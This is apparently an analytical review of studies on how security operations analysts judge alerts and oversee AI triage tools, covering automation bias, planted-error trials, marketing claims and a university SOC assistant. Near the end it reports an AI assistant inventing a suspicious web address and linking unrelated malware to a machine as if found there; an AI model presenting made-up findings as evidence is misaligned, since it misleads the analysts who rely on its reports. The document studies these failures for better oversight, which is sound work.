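Four analysts got all six verdicts right, but none of them gave valid explanations for more than two. The analyst who gave the most valid explanations, four, had one verdict marked wrong. A manager who ranked the analysts by verdicts alone would have placed this analyst below those four.

That analyst's supposed mistake was on the Windows case, where the ground truth is doubtful. Windows computers contact a Microsoft address to test whether they are online, and the researchers scored this traffic as a trivial false alarm. But the traffic came from a load balancer, a device that spreads work over several servers. Moosmann and colleagues write in a footnote that this machine should never have produced such traffic, and they call the case a true alarm. If the footnote is right, nine correct verdicts become wrong and three wrong ones become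 correct. Accuracy would then fall to 54 out of 72, or 75 per cent, and the analyst with four valid explanations would have a perfect score.

### The scanner and the developers

In the easiest case, an internal machine set off 15 alerts in four hours by probing other machines. The asset database identified it as a server running Nessus, a program that checks networks for weaknesses, and the scan was on its normal schedule. All twelve analysts called this a false alarm, but only eight gave the scan as the reason. One failed answer was "client access to the internet", which does not explain why a machine would probe other machines on its network.

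The developers' traffic was much harder to explain. Four alerts concerned outbound connections from the developers' part of the network, and a firewall rule written for these connections had let them through. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one explanation, "developer test", passed. Even that one barely passed, because the third reviewer found it too vague and the reviewer with inside information disagreed.

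Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu" (a free operating system). The researchers concede that this was "not strictly incorrect", but they failed it because this SOC wants analysts to investigate software downloads, which can hide something malicious. The traffic was acceptable only because the developers had permission. An analyst who thinks an Ubuntu download is harmless in itself might well close the same alert for a payroll clerk who had no permission. The label "technically accurate" for the 31 per cent is therefore slightly misleading, because a true answer could still fail.

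### Guesswork, tacit knowledge or strict marking

"False alarm" is usually a safe guess, but always guessing it would not account for the gap between the analysts' verdicts and their explanations. Anyone who did so would have scored 67 per cent on the six alerts here, and the analysts did better. They also recognised the real alerts in 19 of 24 decisions, and that guess would have been wrong in all 24.

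They may have made educated guesses, based on what looked familiar or on trust in the tool. Some participants confirmed that they had judged a case harmless because it felt normal. In the two real cases, security software had already blocked the connection or quarantined the script, and some analysts repeated its label, such as "Suspected Botnet". The WiFi case suggests that trust in the tool is not the full explanation, because the firewall had blocked harmless traffic as malicious and nine analysts rejected that classification.

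Alternatively, analysts may know the reason but be unable to put it into words. Kersten and colleagues found signs of such knowledge when they had junior analysts think aloud. In 22 per cent of investigations, analysts recalled information about related or earlier alerts, with remarks such as "We have another SSH brute force, which happens quite often". Moosmann and colleagues accept that their participants may have known more than they wrote, perhaps because they had little practice in writing explanations. The developers' case fits this explanation well, because people who see that traffic every week could easily recognise it without recalling the rule that permits it.

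Tacit knowledge accounts less well for other evidence. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants often complained about missing information, such as a machine's role or the owner of an address. Nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. Someone with tacit knowledge of a machine would not need to ask what it was for. Some of the analysts' explanations were also false, because they rested on a wrong assumption, such as one about a user's behaviour in the WiFi case. The participants had also had little time to build up tacit knowledge of this network. Most had over ten years in IT, but none had been a SOC analyst for more than three years, and four had done the job for less than six months.

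The grading may also have been stricter than the job requires. A SOC often needs to know only whether an alert requires action. In a later experiment by Kersten and colleagues, an analyst said, "So I don't really understand the attack", but dismissed the alert because no connection had succeeded. That is a good reason at a SOC that escalates only successful attacks, though it might have failed a test that required naming the cause.

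Moosmann and colleagues also allowed only about five minutes a case, which most participants said was not enough. The closest earlier study they found was *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (Kersten, Darré and colleagues, 2025). Its four analysts got 36 of 40 verdicts right and took a median of ten minutes per alert, though thinking aloud probably slowed them down.

Still, the standard was not strict, since a two-word answer could meet it. Analysts also have to give reasons when they hand over a case or answer to a customer. One of the weakest performers wrote "action was prevented, it is OK". If an analyst applied this reasoning to the machine that was trying to reach a malware control server, an infected computer would stay on the network, because blocking the connection does not remove the malware.

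Analysts can also identify key evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. Kersten, Darré and their co-authors gave 54 cybersecurity students a real attack to investigate, in which an outside machine had successfully connected to a victim. Among the students who had a tool to guide their investigation, eight wrongly dismissed the alert, although five of those eight had correctly reported the successful connection, a key piece of evidence. The researchers suspect that the students were unsure what the SOC considered worth escalating. A verdict depends partly on such local rules, so a wrong one does not prove that the analyst misunderstood the attack.

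No single explanation fits all six cases. Familiarity or tacit knowledge seems the most likely explanation for the developers' traffic, while the complaints about missing information suggest that some analysts did not understand what they were judging. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by showing the same traffic again with one decisive fact changed, such as making it come from the accounts department. Analysts who knew why the original was harmless, even if they couldn't explain it, should change their verdict, while those who relied on its familiar look probably would not.

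### Twelve analysts in one SOC

Moosmann and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to other SOCs. The choice of cases affects the figures considerably. Without the scheduled scan, the share of decisions with a valid explanation would fall from about 31 to 25 per cent. Only two cases were real alerts, too few to show how well analysts explain attacks in general. The 72 decisions came from twelve people, so one careless or confused participant could affect six of them.

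The setting may have made the analysts look worse than they are. They worked alone, whereas eleven of the twelve said they normally consult colleagues when unsure. They had to choose between two verdicts and could not pass a case on. They also had no incentive to do well, and one finished in 18 minutes without opening the detailed fields. But they knew that researchers would read their reasons, which may have made them more careful than on an ordinary shift.

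The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but there is much better evidence that a gap can exist, because it appeared in every case, with real alerts and familiar tools.

### What agreement with an AI shows

The participants never saw an AI's verdict, so the study did not measure how they would supervise an AI. But if an assistant had called the developers' traffic a false alarm, eleven of the twelve would have agreed, judging by their own verdicts. The SOC's records would show those eleven agreements, but not that only one of the eleven analysts had a valid explanation.

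Agreeing with an AI's conclusion may also make people examine its reasoning less closely, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). An analyst who already thinks the traffic looks normal may not notice that the assistant has cleared it on the grounds that Ubuntu is safe.

Effort matters too, since approving a verdict takes one click and overturning it may take a search through several logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners, whose concern was shifting from false alarms to the attacks they might miss by relying too heavily on language models.

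An agreement rate provides little information. In an invented example, an assistant gives verdicts on 1,000 alerts and gets 20 wrong. Three analysts each review all 1,000.

| Analyst | Assistant's errors corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Agreement with the assistant | Final verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 98% |
| Checks the evidence | 15 | 10 | 97.5% | 98.5% |
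| Overturns 25 right verdicts | 0 | 25 | 97.5% | 95.5% |

The second and third analysts have the same agreement rate, although the second catches most of the assistant's errors and the third only adds new ones. The first has the highest agreement rate but provides no supervision. The first two have nearly the same final accuracy because the assistant is usually right, but the difference would matter a great deal to the organisation if the 15 errors the second analyst corrected were attacks the assistant had missed.

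In the deployment that *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes, analysts were told to treat the assistant's output as support for their decisions, not as an authoritative judgement. Counting how often they agreed with it would not show whether they followed that instruction. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the general point that how often people side with an AI does not show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

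A better measure records the person's own judgement before the AI's verdict appears. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases in which the two differ, and calculates how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. This would reveal an analyst who always defers to the AI but not one who guesses, because the calculation excludes lucky guesses that match the AI's correct verdict. In the developers' case, it would have excluded eleven of the twelve analysts.

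Planted errors are a more direct test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring how many deliberate faults a reviewer catches, and comparing how often the reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. A reviewer who never overrules a machine that makes mistakes is not checking its verdicts. An absurd verdict would be a poor test, because an analyst could spot it without understanding the network. A harder test would pair an AI verdict of "harmless" with traffic that looks just like the developers' but comes from a machine with no permission to send it.

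Analysts can pass such a test only if they can find the relevant fact in time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for effective oversight, including "epistemic access", which here means being able to know whether the AI is right. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study nominally had this access because they could use the asset database throughout, but several could not find what they needed in the few minutes they had.

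## A randomised trial of an AI agent that sorts reported phishing emails

Microsoft has used planted errors to test one of its own products, an AI agent that triages emails employees have reported as phishing. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Large organisations can receive hundreds or thousands of these reports a week, and most of the reported emails are harmless. Bono, a Microsoft employee, describes a trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) in which 167 outside analysts triaged reported emails with or without the agent's help.

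### Three groups of analysts

Bono began with 93 emails chosen at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts found that 11 were malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to introduce errors to study how people react to its mistakes. For ten of the malicious emails, Bono switched the agent's verdict to benign and attached a generic reason that suited the content. An email impersonating Microsoft 365, for instance, got the reason the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono also switched the verdict on five harmless emails to malicious.

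Each analyst triaged 25 emails, five malicious and 20 harmless. The agent's verdicts were correct except for two planted errors: one malicious email labelled benign and one harmless email labelled malicious. Four of its five malicious verdicts and 19 of its 20 benign verdicts were therefore right. It caught four of the five attacks, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples.

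Bono randomly assigned the analysts to groups. The 52 in the control group got their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group got the five emails with malicious verdicts first. They saw each verdict and could open a short file of reasons, and Bono told them that about 80 per cent of malicious verdicts and 95 per cent of benign ones were correct. The 59 in the "blind" group got the same order as the aware group but did not know that an AI had produced it.

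The blind group separates the effect of the order of the emails from the effect of the agent's advice. It differs from the control group only in the order and from the aware group only in the advice.

The analysts had to classify every email as malicious or harmless, and could not go back. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless email. Under that scoring, an analyst earns more points on average by calling an email malicious whenever the chance that it is malicious exceeds one in five. This may partly explain why the control group wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the ordinary harmless emails.

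### The comparison behind "6.5 times"

The paper's main result is that aware analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure compares the control group's work on the whole queue with the aware group's work on only the emails that the agent judged malicious, because the product normally closes the rest. It also assumes that 11.8 per cent of reports are malicious and that the agent makes no mistakes, as with the original 93 emails.

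Most of the gain follows from those assumptions. If 11.8 per cent of reports are malicious, an analyst without the agent opens about 8.5 emails for each attack, while an analyst who relies only on a perfect agent's verdicts opens one. The table compares this reduction in emails opened per attack, calculated from Bono's assumptions, with the gains the paper reports.

| Malicious share of all reports | Malicious verdicts that are right | Concentration of attacks among the emails opened | Reported gain in attacks found per minute |
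|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 8.5 times | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 6.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

The reported gain is consistently about a quarter below the concentration, probably because aware analysts spent longer on the emails they opened. Bono also applied the closing rule to the blind group's answers, and attributes 83 per cent of the largest gain to the rule and 17 per cent to the verdicts and reasons. By that split, analysts unaware of the agent would have found about 5.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group with the rule alone.

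Putting the emails in order saves little time if analysts still read all of them. The aware group took 50.5 minutes to get through the 25 emails and the control group took 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The paper labels these figures as seconds per email, but they match its other timings only if they are minutes for the whole queue.

*Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025) listed "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" among the agent's early results when Microsoft made it generally available on 18 November 2025. This leaves out "per analyst minute", so a claim about the rate of detection reads as a claim about the total found. The control group found 79 per cent of the malicious emails, so no tool could have found 6.5 times as many in the same queue.

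### The 77 per cent gain in accuracy

The other headline figure, a 77 per cent improvement in verdict accuracy, refers to a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of emails called malicious that really are, with recall, the share of malicious emails that get called malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The control group had a precision of 0.42, a recall of 0.79 and an average F1 of 0.53. For the aware group, Bono again assumed a perfect agent and the closing rule, which gave a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.93. The 77 per cent is the increase in F1 over the control group, adjusted for experience.

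The analysts needed no skill to achieve perfect precision. If the agent never flags a harmless email and closes every email it doesn't flag, analysts cannot raise a false alarm. Someone who approved every verdict without looking would have scored 1.00 on all three measures and beaten the aware group, which dismissed 12 per cent of the attacks that the agent had correctly flagged.

Bono also calculated the scores for an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time. The aware group's precision was then 0.88, its recall 0.70 and its F1 0.77. Alone, the agent would score 0.80 on all three measures. The analysts removed some of its false alarms but also dismissed real attacks, so their F1 was slightly lower than the agent's own. The paper compares the aware group only with unaided analysts. A SOC deciding whether human review is worthwhile would also need the comparison with the agent alone.

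Bono's conclusion that the gain in productivity did not reduce protection is too strong. It rests on the fact that the fall in recall from 0.79 to 0.70 was not statistically significant. After adjustment for experience, the fall was four percentage points (p = 0.50). The paper's research question gives three points either way as an example of an acceptable difference, and a trial with groups of this size could easily miss a larger loss.

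### When the agent was wrong

The planted errors show much more about oversight than the headline figures do. The table gives the share of wrong answers in each group. The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing any verdicts.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% | 0.37 |
| Harmless | Benign | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
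| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Malicious | Benign (planted error) | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |

The last row is direct experimental evidence of automation bias in triage. The control group missed these attacks about as often as other attacks, so the emails were no harder to recognise. When the agent had labelled them benign, analysts missed them 2.7 times as often as the control group did. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages correspond to roughly 26 misses among 56 people with the agent and nine among 52 in the control group.

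Trusting a benign verdict was still reasonable much of the time. It cut wrong answers on ordinary harmless emails from 35 to 14 per cent, or about four fewer false alarms per analyst. It also led to 0.29 more missed attacks per analyst, so the aware group avoided about 14 false alarms for each additional attack it missed. A SOC might accept that trade-off for crude mass phishing but not for a message aimed at the finance director.

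The cause of the misses is less clear. Some analysts may have opened the links and screenshots and found the false reason convincing, while others may have glanced at the verdict and moved on. Only the second behaviour is automation bias in the strict sense of following advice without adequate checking. Separate timings for the planted errors might have helped distinguish the two, but the paper gives none.

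The order of the emails may also have contributed. In the aware group's queue, the wrongly cleared attack was among 19 harmless emails, while one in five of the control group's emails was malicious throughout. People get worse at detecting attacks as attacks become rarer, so some of the 26 might have missed the email even without the verdict. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, so its results could settle this, but the paper compares error rates only between the aware and control groups.

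The same difficulty affects the results on time. Four of the five malicious emails were among the first five in the aware group's queue, and people usually work more slowly at the start of an unfamiliar task. The aware group spent 53 per cent longer than the control group on each malicious email (about 2.8 minutes against 1.9) and somewhat less time on each harmless one (1.8 against 2.4, p = 0.13). Bono takes this as a sign that analysts used the agent to direct their attention and did not simply accept its malicious verdicts, but the order of the emails could also have contributed to the difference.

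The analysts' answers are better evidence against rubber-stamping. Aware analysts rejected 46 per cent of the false malicious verdicts but only 12 per cent of the true ones, so they were clearly examining the emails. The control group, which received no advice, told the two kinds of email apart about as well.

Planted errors also differ from real ones. The agent had originally judged all these emails correctly, but the emails it misjudges in practice may be hard for people too. Unaided analysts would then miss more than 17 per cent, and the wrong verdict could do more or less harm than in the trial. Bono also made sure that no false reason obviously conflicted with its email, whereas an attentive analyst might spot the flaw in the reason given for a real mistake.

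### Experience, incentives and explanations

Some researchers suspect that careless participants account for much of the evidence on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. Studies in which experts did something close to their real job found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. The survey suggests that participants in the other studies had little incentive to check the automated output.

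The effect was large even though Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar job for performance-related pay. Their pay also rewarded speed, as many SOCs do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Bono did that by telling the aware group how often each kind of verdict was right. The figures did not prevent the misses. They may have reduced them, but we can't tell because no group saw the verdicts without the figures.

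The SOC practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed ranked overreliance as a greater concern than hallucination (an AI making things up). Many were still willing to adopt language models, citing competitive pressure. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment that compares senior and junior analysts under time pressure and varies what the model shows them. The Microsoft trial did only part of this. Bono recorded experience and reports that recall was eight or nine points higher among analysts in their first year than among the rest, perhaps because they triage more phishing in their daily work. The paper does not show whether they were also more likely to accept a wrong verdict.

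The form of the explanation may matter as well. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each triage 16 simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They answered correctly 65 per cent of the time with a confidence bar alone, 71 per cent with a short written reason, and 78 per cent with a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the verdict (for example, that the alert would have had a lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats). They did best, at 82 per cent, with a confidence bar and an optional written reason, though not significantly better than with the counterfactual.

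People read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The Microsoft agent's reasons are also short passages of prose, so a counterfactual might have helped the aware group by giving them a fact to check. But counterfactuals also imposed the heaviest mental workload. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. The higher scores could therefore come from people following good advice more often, without getting better at catching bad advice.

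### Emails that nobody opens

In normal use, analysts would never see most of the emails in the trial. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent classifies an email it judges harmless as a false positive and resolves the alert, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious. The agent records its reasons and steps in both cases, so an analyst can look up a closed email and change the verdict, but the normal process doesn't require this.

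Bono argues that the trial supports this rule. Analysts tend to agree with benign verdicts anyway, so showing them those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. The argument has some merit, since a reviewer who accepts nearly half of the false benign verdicts is a poor safeguard. But the aware group still caught the other 54 per cent, and analysts would catch none of those under the closing rule.

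Of 1,000 reported emails, 118 would be malicious at the rate in Bono's sample. At the rates in the experimental queues, the agent would catch 80 per cent of these attacks, and 80 per cent of the emails it flagged would be malicious. It would flag 118 emails, of which 94 would be attacks and 24 harmless. It would close the other 882, including 24 attacks that no analyst would see.

The next table applies the trial's error rates to this queue, assuming that analysts would perform as they did in the trial.

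| Arrangement | Emails analysts open | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts work without the agent | 1,000 | 97 | 21 | 312 |
| Agent closes benign verdicts unseen | 118 | 83 | 35 | 13 |
| Analysts see the verdicts and open everything | 1,000 | 96 | 22 | 133 |

Of the 35 attacks missed under the closing rule, 24 are never opened and 11 are wrongly dismissed by analysts. Opening the 882 unopened emails would catch about 13 more attacks. At 1.8 minutes each, this would take around 26 hours, or two hours per attack, and add 120 false alarms. Bono calls the benefit minimal, but a SOC could reasonably decide that two hours is worth spending to stop a phishing email that might give an intruder a foothold. The employee who reported the email was already suspicious, but colleagues may have received the same message and trusted it.

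The number of unseen attacks depends heavily on the assumptions. If the agent caught 95 per cent of attacks, about six in the 1,000 emails would go unseen. If it caught 80 per cent and a fifth of the reports were malicious, 40 would. The trial took place before general release and Bono expected the agent to improve afterwards, so its current error rate may well be lower. A SOC would still have to review some closed emails to measure the rate on its own network.

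The closing rule also limits what the agent can learn. Analysts can correct a verdict and tell the agent to apply the correction to similar emails, but they will mostly correct false alarms, because those are the mistakes they see. They can correct a wrongly closed attack only if someone finds it another way.

Microsoft has since extended the same agent, in preview, to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, including signs that someone is trying common passwords on many accounts. The agent closes these alerts under the same rule, but it cannot yet learn from analysts' feedback on them. The phishing trial provides little evidence about how well it handles them, because an email can largely be judged from its contents and links, whereas judging an unusual login may depend on something that only somebody elsewhere in the organisation knows.

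### The Cloud Security Alliance test of Dropzone's tool

A second randomised test concerns alerts that have already passed triage. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compares analysts working with and without an AI investigation tool from the company Dropzone AI. The alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security, says in its press release that 148 people with varying experience took part in July and August 2025. Each investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to files in Amazon's cloud storage and one about failed logins to Microsoft's identity service. The control group used ordinary security tools from Amazon and Microsoft.

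The people with Dropzone's tool finished the first alert 45 per cent faster and the second 61 per cent faster. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97 per cent of them correctly decided whether the first alert needed further action, against 68 per cent of the control group. On the second alert, the figures were 85 and 63 per cent. The advertised gain of "22–29%" is therefore a difference in percentage points.

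The control group's scores are in doubt. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives them as 86 and 81 per cent, though its scores for the AI group match those above. The AI group's advantage would then be only 11 and 4 points. If the groups were equal in size, 4 points would be about three people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The discrepancy does not affect the gain in speed.

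The alliance also scored each written investigation for completeness, meaning how many of seven expected steps it covered. Between the first alert and the second, completeness fell by 29 per cent in the control group and by 16 per cent in the group with the tool. The alliance attributes the fall to fatigue, but two investigations are much less work than a full shift, and the second alert may have been harder to write about. The score also doesn't measure how well people understood the case, because they could cover a step by restating what the tool had found.

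Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review presents this as a sign that the gains did not come from overreliance, but testing for overreliance requires cases in which the tool is wrong, and the alliance's summaries report no results for such cases. The summaries also report that 94 per cent of the people who used the tool came away with a more positive view of AI. This is not wholly reassuring, because in the labelling experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, people with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its errors.

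Dropzone AI sells the tool and is a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance. The alliance says that the company supported the project but did not influence its content, and that the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Dropzone AI calls the study independent and uses it in its marketing, next to a claim that its agents completely automate first-tier triage. Participants in the study investigated two alerts that somebody had already escalated, so it did not test that use and provides no evidence on how many attacks the tool would miss if it closed alerts by itself.

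## An AI assistant in a working security operations centre

Participants in both of those trials worked on cases that researchers had prepared. *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, published in September 2026, describes how analysts used an AI assistant on their own tickets in the SOC of a large university. The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the reports that analysts later filed. Nobody had an independent record of the right answers, so the comparison shows where analysts and the assistant disagreed but not which mistakes they shared.

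### Learning the job before automating it

Two doctoral students spent about fourteen months in the SOC as tier-1 analysts. They trained on its tools, worked regular shifts and kept notes on delays, doubts and the constant switching between tools. Most of their colleagues were also students. The SOC had 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, each working 10 to 20 hours a week, along with two full-time analysts and two managers.

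This method, which anthropologists call participant observation, can reveal habits that interviews miss. But the same two people also built the assistant, were its first users and later categorised how analysts had used it, so they had an interest in the result.

They noticed that analysts spent only a small part of their time on a ticket judging whether the alert was a real intrusion, and much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting. They decided to automate gathering the evidence and drafting the report, and to leave the decision to the analyst. This division is sensible, but the tasks are not fully separate, because analysts may come to understand a case while they collect the evidence. Endsley and Kiris suspected that passively receiving information lowered awareness in their navigation experiment.

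### From ticket to draft

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a workshop paper of February 2026, follow an earlier version of the assistant through one investigation. The alert concerned a connection from the university's network to a domain associated with malware. The agent went through the steps that a tier-1 analyst would take:

1. It retrieved logs of the connection from the SIEM.
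2. It looked up the domain and its numerical address on VirusTotal, a website that collects verdicts from many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the internal address of the machine that had made the connection.
4. It used the network's records of which device held that address to find the machine's name.
5. It looked up the machine's owner in a directory.
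6. It wrote a report concluding that the machine was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

Most of these lookups use information returned by an earlier one, so the agent alternates between working out what information is still missing and calling a tool to get it, until it can write up the case.

The version that other analysts used worked in the same way. It ran on a computer inside the SOC, so sensitive data stayed on the organisation's network. Its tools could read data but could not close a ticket, disable an account or block an address. The researchers argue that the worst result of a failed run is therefore a wasted investigation. That is true of direct damage to the systems, but a wrong draft could still persuade an analyst to close the ticket for a real attack.

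An analyst enters a ticket number, and the assistant investigates and drafts a report with a verdict, evidence and recommended actions. The analyst can inspect each query and its raw result, ask questions, add facts or start again. The analyst then files a closing report under their own name. Analysts can also rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, including the order of the checks and when to abandon a line of inquiry.

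Analysts hardly used the assistant at first, and only three of the tickets studied date from the first four weeks. The assistant presented its lookups as text, so analysts could not tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the lookup. On 28 May the researchers began attaching screenshots of the pages the tools had consulted, which the language model could not fake because it handled only text. Use then grew, and in the last four weeks measured, analysts ran 48 per cent of the SOC's tickets through the assistant.

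The researchers conclude that analysts will adopt an assistant only if its output is easy to verify as well as accurate. The timing supports this conclusion, although analysts were also getting used to the tool. However, a screenshot proves only what a page showed, so the analyst still has to check whether the address or file on the page is relevant to the case.

### The drafts and the closed tickets

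The detailed comparison covers 108 tickets dated up to the end of July 2026, from six analysts. Three of the analysts handled 100 of the tickets. To reduce the risk that users would miss errors, the researchers offered the assistant only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, all with at least six months in the job.

Analysts used the draft's text unchanged on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63, and wrote their own report on the other ten. They kept at least some of the text on 91 per cent of tickets, but kept the draft's verdict on only 67 per cent. The table shows what happened to each kind of verdict. The paper gives most of these counts, and the rest are calculated from its totals.

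| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommendation deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

"Assistant's verdict" is the conclusion in the draft, and "Tickets" is the number of drafts with that verdict. The three "Closed as" columns show the verdict in the analyst's own report. The analyst and the assistant agreed on 72 tickets: 38 benign, 12 uncertain and 22 malicious. "Recommendation deleted" is the number of tickets on which the assistant recommended an action, such as isolating a machine, and the analyst's report included none. In two of those cases, somebody had already taken the action.

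Analysts often deleted the assistant's recommendation but kept the evidence above it. The researchers reasonably see this as a sign that the assistant was useful even when analysts did not accept its judgement. Because of these deletions, the 91 per cent figure, which measures how often analysts reused the assistant's text, is a poor guide to how far they trusted its conclusions.

The direction of the changes matters more for oversight. Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of those changes made the verdict less serious. They never added an action that the assistant had not recommended, and they accepted all 38 benign verdicts. These decisions may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless and the assistant was cautious. But the deployment provides no example of an analyst catching an attack that the assistant had labelled benign. That kind of error misled nearly half the analysts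 with AI advice in Microsoft's trial.

### Seven outright conflicts

On seven tickets, the assistant's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The researchers consider only one of the seven a clear mistake by the assistant.

In that case, a Windows computer had triggered the alert by contacting a website that shows visitors their own IP address. The site is harmless, but malware that steals information uses such sites, so a detection rule flags visits to them. For background, the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one such piece of malware, identified there by its hash (a fingerprint calculated from a file).

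Nothing connected that file with the computer. The assistant looked up the hash anyway, named the malware as though it had been on the machine, and stated that the traffic matched its behaviour. The same draft noted that a search for matching activity on the computer had found nothing. An authentic screenshot of the VirusTotal page would still have supported the wrong conclusion. To catch this error, an analyst has to know which parts of a ticket describe the machine and which only explain why the rule exists.

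Banstola and colleagues describe a similar error in the earlier version. A rule had flagged a web request as a possible attempt to inject commands into a database using the REVERSE function. The agent relied on the rule and on VirusTotal, called the request malicious and recommended isolating the host. One of the researchers, working as the analyst, told it to examine the underlying traffic. The request was for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", and the agent changed its verdict to a probable false alarm. The agent could have read this evidence from the start, but it needed a person who knew to direct it there.

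The other six conflicts are harder to score. In four of them, a firewall had blocked incoming traffic whose contents matched a rule for malware control messages. The traffic came from Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services, and the source addresses had clean reputations. The assistant put more weight on the match, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because the firewall had blocked the traffic.

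The assistant and the analysts could both be right, because the assistant may have been judging whether someone had attempted an attack, and the analysts whether anybody needed to act. A clean reputation is also weak evidence that a machine is harmless, because anyone can rent one from a cloud company. Researchers who took the closed tickets as ground truth would count all four as errors by the assistant. The SOC's convention of labelling failed attacks "benign" would then make the assistant look less accurate than it is.

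### Facts that the tools did not return

On twelve tickets, the assistant's tools returned nothing about the device, its user or the contents of the traffic, and the analyst filled in the missing fact by hand. The analyst knew another place to look or had access that the assistant lacked, so better connections between systems might close many of these gaps.

Some empty results may only reflect a narrow search. One analyst pointed out that the assistant had found nothing in Microsoft Defender, a security product, because it had searched only one type of log. The draft's "no results" was accurate but covered only that log type. To see that, the analyst needed to know how the SOC's logs were organised.

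The analysts also had knowledge that was not in any system the assistant could search. Of the 26 tickets the assistant left uncertain and analysts closed as benign, 15 came from the same rule, which detects Cloudflare tunnels. These tunnels make a machine on a private network reachable from the internet. Some attackers use them to control hijacked computers, but the analysts knew that university students often set them up for their own projects.

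The researchers call the assistant's hesitation "a missing prior, not a reasoning failure", meaning that it did not know how common innocent tunnels were. That seems fair, but an intruder's tunnel from a student's laptop could look the same as an innocent one, so knowing that most tunnels are innocent does not establish that a particular one is. On 26 tickets, analysts removed the assistant's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. Later readers of those reports would not learn that the evidence had left the question open.

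Thurner and colleagues heard about the same problem from a SOC manager whose language model kept flagging scheduled nightly backups as possible data theft. Analysts can tell the model about local practice to prevent such false alarms, but a rule that is too broad can make it miss real attacks. One university analyst told the assistant that nothing ending in the university's own domain name was malicious. That rule would clear a lot of harmless traffic, but it would also clear any university server that an intruder had taken over.

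### Whether the analysts stayed vigilant

The researchers say their observations "seem to alleviate" the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. Analysts read the drafts, changed verdicts and refused to rely on text they could not check. On 51 tickets they added at least one screenshot of their own, so they evidently consulted some sources themselves.

One analyst also found that the assistant had made up a web address. On a ticket about a Cloudflare tunnel, the assistant listed the address as suspicious, although it appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's results. The address fitted the pattern that the alert described, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

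The researchers recorded only one ticket, apparently this one, on which an analyst asked the assistant to explain its method or source. On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent no message after the opening request. They may have checked the raw results on the screen without needing to ask anything, so their silence does not show whether they checked.

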